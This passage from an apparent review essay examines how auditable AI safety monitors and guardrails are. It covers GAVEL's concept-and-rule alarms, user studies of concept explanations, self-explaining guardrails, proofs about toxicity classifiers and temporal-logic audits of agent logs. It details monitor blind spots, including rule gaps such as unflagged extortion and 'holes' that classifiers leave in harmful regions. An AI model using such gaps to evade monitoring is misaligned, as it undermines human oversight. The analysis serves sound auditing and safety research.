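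An auditor can reconstruct this decision exactly. The rule holds because content creation is present and so is one of the three alternatives, "click". If the score for "click" had stayed below 0.55, the rule would have failed and the monitor would not have raised the alarm. An auditor can't tell from a single classifier's score of 0.93 what the alarm depended on. When all the comparison monitors flagged a harmless lesson on database queries, Rozenfeld and colleagues could only guess that a remark about "arbitrary results" was the cause.

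The entry does not explain why the "click" score was 0.91. For each token, GAVEL's detector takes in more than 50,000 numbers from Mistral-7B, and nobody can tell from them why the score was high. Some of the score may come from leakage. The quoted words mark where the score peaked, but the text that caused the peak may come earlier, because both the activations and the recurrent detector carry information forward. A single classifier that scores every token, like the control in GAVEL's tests, can mark a place in the text just as well.

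A highlighted passage can also omit part of the reason for an alert. Rozenfeld and colleagues show an excerpt from a simulated tax scam with three concepts highlighted: building trust, taxation and personal information. Their rule for tax scams requires taxation and a threat, so the three highlighted concepts would not satisfy it. A useful log has to store a passage for every condition in the rule, even if the passages are many turns apart. It also has to show the rule that ran, since the readable version of GAVEL's phishing rule doesn't match its formula.

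Readable rules make some gaps easy to confirm. Suppose an assistant threatens to smash a shop's windows unless the owner sends gift cards. GAVEL has concepts for threats, payment tools and telling someone to send something, but none of its nine rules fires on these three alone. Rozenfeld and colleagues offer the rules as a demonstration, not a complete policy. An auditor who thinks of extortion can confirm the gap in a minute by reading the rules, whereas checking a single classifier for the same gap would require a set of test conversations.

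### How well people use named concepts

An explanation made of named concepts helps only if people can recognise those concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on image classifiers with 125 online participants. They recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when there were 8, and 56.8% when there were 32. Most wanted explanations with no more than 32 concepts. One explanation in the paper uses 37 concepts to explain a prediction of "bedroom", with "sky" counting in favour and "coffee table" against.

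By that standard, GAVEL's 23 concepts are manageable, and a phishing alarm involves only four of them. R²-Guard has 35 categories and 52 rules, and LLMSymGuard has 134 features, so a full explanation from either would probably overwhelm most people.

Participants were poor at predicting what the model would do. They were right 64.8% of the time with explanations that used 8 concepts and 60.0% with explanations that used example images. Results varied widely between people, and Ramaswamy and colleagues see little or no advantage for concepts over example images. A Boolean rule should be easier to apply than a weighted sum, since anyone who knows which concepts the probes have detected can work out the rule's result. But to predict the result for a new conversation, an auditor first has to guess which concepts the probes will detect.

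Extra information about a model can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The experiments compared models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether people could see their workings. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow it when that would have helped them. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

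An auditor looking for wrong alarms has a similar job, so I would show only the conditions that decided an alarm and let the auditor click to see the other scores.

Experts might do better than the general public, but a study with doctors is only modestly encouraging. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose 10 photographs each. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion, with scores for 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could correct a score with a slider and watch the diagnosis update. The model misdiagnosed 3 of the 10 photographs, yet only 7 of the 12 participants moved a slider. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the diagnosis.

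In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who had sliders, 23 used them. About two thirds of their changes were to the less accurate of two models, so people tended to intervene more when the model made more mistakes.

Concept explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's, but accuracy did not rise significantly. People can also agree with a model's mistakes, so agreement alone is not a benefit, and Furby and colleagues found that trust was sometimes misplaced. Adding sliders to the concepts made little difference to accuracy. However, with only 12 experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

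None of these participants worked with a safety monitor. The test with planted faults described earlier would measure auditing directly, and it need not be large. If auditors found half the faults with only a score, and 70% when they also had the concepts and the rule, about 93 independent judgements per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Correcting a concept and changing a rule

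An auditor's correction to a wrong concept can have side effects. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* measured such effects using automated edits to image classifiers.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) moderately raised the scores of concepts present in each image. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this corrected 41% of the wrong predictions and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong. On bird pictures, it corrected 61% of the wrong predictions and made 9.9% of the right ones wrong. Most bird predictions were already right, so these percentages amount to about 830 corrected errors and 440 new ones.

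Correcting one concept also leaves related ones unchanged in many concept models, as *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out. Suppose the phishing probes score a quoted scam as an instruction to the reader. The auditor may have to correct all three directive scores by hand, even though the errors share a single cause.

Editing a rule has more predictable effects than retraining a single classifier. If a developer adds "AND deceptive" to the phishing rule, the edit can remove alarms but not create them, because an extra condition can't make a rule easier to satisfy. Adding an alternative with OR can only create alarms. An operator that has stored the concept scores can also run old conversations through the new rule and list every outcome that changes. If "deceptive" had no probe before, the new probe would first have to process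 those conversations. Developers can replay old conversations through a retrained classifier too, but they can't know in advance which way its decisions will move.

Some guardrails without a rule layer also accept new policies without retraining. The operator of YuFeng-XGuard, a language-model guardrail from Alibaba, can write a new category into its instructions. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 score of 0.91 in a test with new rules for an online shop. When the instructions widened or narrowed an existing category, the score was 0.75, and 35% of the alarms were wrong. A general-purpose reasoning model four times the size scored only 0.77 on that second test, so moving a category's boundary seems to be hard for language models in general. A composed monitor would face the same difficulty if the change required a probe to learn a new boundary.

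### Guardrails that give reasons

A single classifier can also come with an explanation. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built LEG, a small classifier that judges whether a prompt is unsafe and highlights the words responsible. To get training labels, they asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and then why it was unsafe. One of the two questions assumed the wrong answer, and they used the words GPT-4o-mini chose only if it rejected that assumption.

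The largest version's highlights matched such labels with F1 scores of 66 to 80 on familiar datasets and 38 to 77 on unfamiliar ones. This shows that LEG picks words that another model would pick. To test separately whether the highlights are faithful, meaning that they reflect what caused the decision, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that LEG had highlighted most confidently and ran the classifier again. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version when its training and test data came from the same dataset.

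| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Two masked | Three masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The highlighted words clearly mattered on AEGIS2.0. On WildGuardMix, the classifier did nearly as well with its top three words masked, so those words can't have been the whole reason for most of its alarms. The main results also don't include a comparison with masking random words, which would show how much of each drop comes from masking any words at all.

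Written explanations are easier to read but harder to trust. YuFeng-XGuard generates a risk category as its first token and then an explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the decision. Its training also rewards explanations that fit the chosen category. When the category is wrong, the model may still produce a fluent explanation that gives an auditor no sign of the error.

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tried to tie the reasons more closely to the decision. Their guardrail, LR-Guard, adds 32 special tokens to each prompt and learns to use their activations to develop and compare a harmless and a harmful reading. After the decision, a second component can turn these activations into a text explanation on request.

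The activations do affect LR-Guard's decisions. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a prompt with the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct answer. Its written explanations are less dependable. One annotator compared 100 reconstructed explanations with those of the model that LR-Guard had learned from. All three parts of the explanation kept their meaning in 72 cases, and in 15 the written conclusion contradicted LR-Guard's decision. An auditor would notice a contradiction. But if the conclusion matches the decision and the stated reason isn't what led to it, the auditor wouldn't notice, and this comparison wouldn't reveal it either.

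Written rules avoid part of this problem, because the program computes the alarm from the concept scores using the same rule that appears in the log. The faithfulness of the individual probes is still in doubt. Auditors can test a probe much as Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG, by removing or rewording the text that should matter and checking whether the score changes.

### Proofs about classifiers and checks of event logs

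Tests on examples can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for stronger guarantees for three toxicity classifiers that they had built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded each classifier's final activations on 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ for each coordinate. The last step of each classifier has the same form as a linear probe, so the lowest score anywhere in the box is

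σ(Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b)

If this number is above the alarm threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. No box passed, even when the researchers used several smaller boxes for each classifier. Each classifier therefore had "holes", points inside a harmful region that it would treat as harmless.

A hole may not correspond to a real attack. Suppose activations have two coordinates, four harmful texts lie at (0, 1), (4, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and the classifier flags any point whose coordinates add up to more than 0.5. It flags all four texts. The box around them also contains the corner (0, 0), which the classifier doesn't flag, but no harmful text lies there. Boxes with thousands of coordinates have far more corners like this, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn a hole back into text to check.

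The boxes also fitted some classifiers poorly. A single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of new toxic texts, so even a successful proof would have missed most of them. When the researchers instead described the harmful region with overlapping bell-shaped clusters, they could certify 90% of it for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, at thresholds chosen to balance the two kinds of error.

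The same formula would work for linear concept probes. If every probe in an AND rule stays above its threshold throughout a box, the rule fires throughout the box. The phishing rule itself has only 16 possible inputs, so a developer can check them all. But a proof for one box would not cover attacks whose activations fall outside it.

Formal rules have a clearer advantage when the order of events matters. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) divides the audit of an agent's log into two steps. A language model labels the events, and a program then checks the labels against rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One example rule is that a shop must not ship a product until it has confirmed payment. The program goes through the log in order and reports a violation at the first shipment without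 an earlier confirmation. Under another rule, that the company must eventually pay every valid invoice, the program counts an unpaid invoice as neither a violation nor a success until the matter is settled.

With this division of labour, small models matched or beat leading language models that judged whole logs on their own. The leading models became less accurate as related events moved further apart and the number of rules grew. The program also identifies the event behind each violation, so the auditor knows which label to check. GAVEL could not express the shipping rule, because its presence vector does not record the order of concepts.

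### Shared rules and legal duties

The plan to share GAVEL's rules follows the example of security tools such as Snort, which checks network traffic against written rules, and YARA, which does the same for files. Such rules need upkeep. Snort rules carry revision numbers, and Sigma, a similar format for searching system logs, has a field for known causes of false alarms. Rozenfeld and colleagues credit rule sharing with both precision and wide reach, but give no figures on false alarms or maintenance. These tools show that organisations can share readable rules, but not how accurate such rules would be for AI.

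A YARA rule matches the same bytes on every computer, but each developer has to train its own detector for "creating content", and the result can depend heavily on the training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the same 32 visual concepts on two image collections. Most recognised their concepts well, but the weights learned from the two collections pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average similarity below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical. Two classifiers for the same concept might still agree on many images, but sharing a name doesn't guarantee that they will.

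Sharing GAVEL's training texts along with its rules reduces this risk, and a shared set of test conversations for each concept would reduce it further. More readers would also catch more mistakes. In GAVEL's published list, for example, the definition of "go somewhere" repeats the one for "download or install".

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article does not require readable rules or prescribe how a system reaches its decisions, so it allows a single classifier as well as a composed monitor.

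Alamdari and colleagues cite research suggesting that audit requirements without clear standards can produce superficial compliance. They also cite an argument that auditors need explicit criteria they can verify. A log with the exact rule, its version and a score for each condition would let an outside auditor recompute every alarm. To find missed attacks, the auditor would also need a sample of the conversations that raised no alarm.
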